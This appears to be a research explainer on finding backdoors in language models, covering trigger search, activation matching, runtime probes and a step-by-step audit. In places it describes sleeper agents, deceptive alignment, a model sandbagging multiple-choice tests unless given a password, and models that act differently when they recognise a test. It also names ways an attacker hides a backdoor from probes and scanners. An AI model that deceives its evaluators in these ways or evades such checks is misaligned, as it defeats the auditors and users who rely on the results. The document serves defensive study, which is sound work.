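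Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are considerably easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more of the five tokens usually did. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also finds that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses until only the exact phrase works. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss triggers planted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model, and recommends using the scanner as one component among several.

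### Working backwards from the bad behaviour

*Trigger inversion* looks for an input that produces a given response. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) and *CSO-LLM* (2026) both build candidate triggers one token at a time, keeping those that push the model furthest towards the response. The earlier paper excludes tokens that naturally suggest the response, such as "awful" when the response is to label a review negative, because they would have that effect in any model. If only the complete trigger has an effect, partial triggers can't guide this kind of search.

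*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested inversion on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with five tokens and uses gradients to replace them until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It never recovered the planted trigger. Many other strings can make a model comply with a harmful request, and the search found some of these *jailbreaks* instead.

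Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger in the pool and knew where in the prompt to insert it. A random pool of 24,000 tokens has only a 24% chance of containing a given token from a 100,000-token vocabulary, though a tester could try the whole vocabulary.

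A high rank is weak evidence that an input is a planted trigger when most other inputs also score highly. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly small changes in the input alter the behaviour's dependence on the model's weights. Planted triggers tended to reduce this effect sharply, while most jailbreaks didn't. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods.

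Some researchers argue that a tester has to know which behaviour to look for. An ordinary instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's output as reliably as any trigger, so a search for phrases that merely change behaviour will find many harmless ones. Microsoft's scanner nearly raised a false alarm of this kind on a model with no backdoor, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually similar.

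BAIT, a method covered in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. If training has taught the model a fixed response, supplying its first token after ordinary prompts should make the rest likely. The tester tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, BAIT detected backdoors in 77% of the Llama models, and their own scanner detected them in 83%. BAIT doesn't apply if the backdoor has no fixed response.

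Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify exactly. After training on several names for Joe Biden, one model in *ToxScreen* also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A tester would therefore find the general topic more easily than the phrases the attacker used. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" from the bad action and the model's internal representations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

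### Watching the activations

A tester who monitors a model in use doesn't have to find the trigger beforehand. A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%, meaning a probe had a more than 99% chance of scoring a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one. Some of these probes were trained only on pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

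Even at 99%, an average of 1% of ordinary inputs would score higher than a triggered one, which is 10,000 out of a million daily requests. An attacker who knows the probe could also train the model to avoid the pattern it detects.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a publicly available one that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two differ on other prompts. The method resembles the voting test, except that the tester makes only one copy, which learns activations as well as behaviour. The ordinary prompts almost certainly omit the trigger, so the copy cannot learn how the suspect model responds to it.

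They tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On triggered prompts, the difference was 7 to 205 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. It was 15 standard deviations above for a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and 65 and 95 for two models that had memorised an exact string at the end of the prompt.

The method can also search for triggers, because prompts related to a trigger score highly too. One backdoor responded only to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts on different topics, those that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average. A tester who reads the top 5% of groups would read 26, most of them harmless. A language model that had no information about the triggers generated the groups, but the researchers had asked for a few on related topics, which makes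 the search look easier than it is. They don't expect the search to find a trigger that is an arbitrary memorised string.

Hiding the backdoor from this test made it less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the group that revealed the backdoor dropped from first place to 86th in the most effective case, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They tried this on only one backdoor, so other triggers may be easier to hide.

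### Which triggers each method can find

The hardest trigger for these methods to find is a random five-token string that the model has memorised, that works only when complete, and that the attacker will use once.

| Method | What it depends on | Would it catch the random single-use string? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting training examples | The model reproduces the trigger in several different outputs | Possibly, if training repeated it often; not if the attacker edited the weights |
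| Trying every token | A single token is enough | No |
| Inversion by gradients or one token at a time | Parts of the trigger have some effect | No |
| BAIT | The response is a fixed sequence | Possibly, because the form of the trigger doesn't matter |
| Reconstructing a semantic trigger | The trigger has a meaning | No |
| Searching by activation matching | Prompts related to the trigger also score highly | No |
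| Probe on each incoming prompt | The model's activations show that it is about to misbehave | Possibly, when the string arrives |
| Activation matching on each incoming prompt | The trigger changes activations in a way that the copy hasn't learned | Probably, when the string arrives |

The last two methods do better because they are runtime tests, and the attacker has to supply the trigger.

### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

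*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly, unless it sees signs that it is no longer in training. ARC compares this with the detection game as follows.

| Detection game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Target | A robustly aligned model, which behaves well outside training too |
| Altered function | The deceptively aligned model |
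| Trigger | An input with signs that the model is outside training |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Input distribution | Typical training inputs |
| Disagreement rate | How often the two models behave differently on those inputs |

The comparison seems at first to favour the tester. If the two models often behaved differently during training, training would correct the bad behaviour. ARC assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which for neural networks is similar to the VC dimension $d$. Any disagreement that survives training should then be rare compared with $1/d$, which is the condition under which the voting test works.

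ARC doesn't expect this conclusion to carry over to deceptive models. In the game, the trigger is a random input, so a relearned model is no more likely to be wrong there than anywhere else. But a deceptive model's trigger follows from its reasoning about its situation. Similar training may produce that reasoning again, and the relearned models may then misbehave at the same input. Their votes would all match the output of the function being tested, so the tester would accept the trigger.

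Other ways of smoothing out a strange function may also fail, because they steer toward simple or general solutions, and ARC notes that goal-directed reasoning might be one. Activation matching has the advantage of starting from a separate model, but it can't help if that model would deceive in the same way.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a large number of clean results can be weak evidence of how it behaves on real requests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real requests but never on a prompt it classifies as a test. An auditor runs 10,000 test prompts, and the model misclassifies 1% of them as real requests. Only those 100 prompts can produce a failure, and there is a 37% chance that none of them does. If the model could not recognise tests, the auditor would expect about 100 failures.

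Haselhorst and colleagues measured the activations of a Gemma 2 model that other researchers had trained to hide its abilities on multiple-choice questions, a common type of test. The model answered them almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Its activations differed from those of a matched copy by 12.7 standard deviations more on multiple-choice prompts than on ordinary ones.

The auditor could see the difference because only some of the prompts had the giveaway format. A model that detected tests from subtler signs might treat every prompt in the audit as a test, leaving no ordinary prompts for comparison. Real requests from past use are therefore better test material than prompts written for the audit, though they can also reveal the audit, for example by mentioning outdated events.

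### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to use a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters to write code and answer customers. It has the weights and a clean model from the same family, but no training data. It could reasonably start with the tests that need little compute, then measure how well the searches work before relying on them.

1. **Fix the version.** The company records a cryptographic hash of the files and scans them for malware, since loading a model can run code. It can then say which model the later results apply to, but nothing yet about the weights.

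2. **Define the bad behaviours.** It writes a scoring rule for each, such as insecure code or the disclosure of customer data. Later results cover only these behaviours.

3. **Run ordinary requests.** If 30,000 past requests produce no bad output, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 such requests would. This assumes that the model doesn't recognise the audit and that nobody deliberately sends a trigger.

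4. **Plant some triggers.** A colleague puts different backdoors into 20 copies of the clean model, using few poisoned examples, and keeps the triggers secret. The company runs the next three steps on these copies, on several unaltered models and on the downloaded one. If it finds 18 of the 20, its detection rate for backdoors planted in this way is at least 72%, with 95% confidence.

5. **Extract training examples.** If Microsoft's method finds a phrase that reliably produces insecure code, the company can say that the model is unsafe on that phrase, and anyone can check this. It can't say that someone planted the phrase, because a jailbreak may have the same effect. A clean scan supports only the statement that the scan found nothing, together with the detection rate from step 4.

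6. **Try every token.** Testing 100,000 tokens on 20 prompts each takes two million runs for each behaviour and each position in the prompt. The company keeps tokens that produce the bad behaviour at least five times. It will miss a token that works half the time in only 0.6% of cases. If the behaviour occurs by chance on 2% of prompts, about four harmless tokens will pass as well, and a further 150 prompts for each will identify them. If no token remains, the company can say that single-token triggers with a success rate of 50% or more are unlikely at the tested positions.

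7. **Compare activations.** The company fine-tunes the clean model to match the downloaded one and reads the highest-scoring groups of prompts. A high score gives it a topic to investigate, but isn't proof of a backdoor, because two honestly trained models also differ. A low score on every group supports a statement about the topics in those groups only.

8. **Keep checking in use.** It leaves the matched copy or a probe running on incoming requests and holds back the most suspicious answers. It can then state how many requests it flags per day and how often the check caught the planted triggers.

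Suppose the company initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and steps 5 to 7 found 18 of the 20 planted backdoors with no false alarms but found nothing in the downloaded model. The chance that the model has a backdoor like the planted ones then falls to about 0.1%, or 0.28% if the detection rate is only 72%. The chance stays at 1% for a backdoor triggered only by a complete, random five-token string that never appears in the extracted text.
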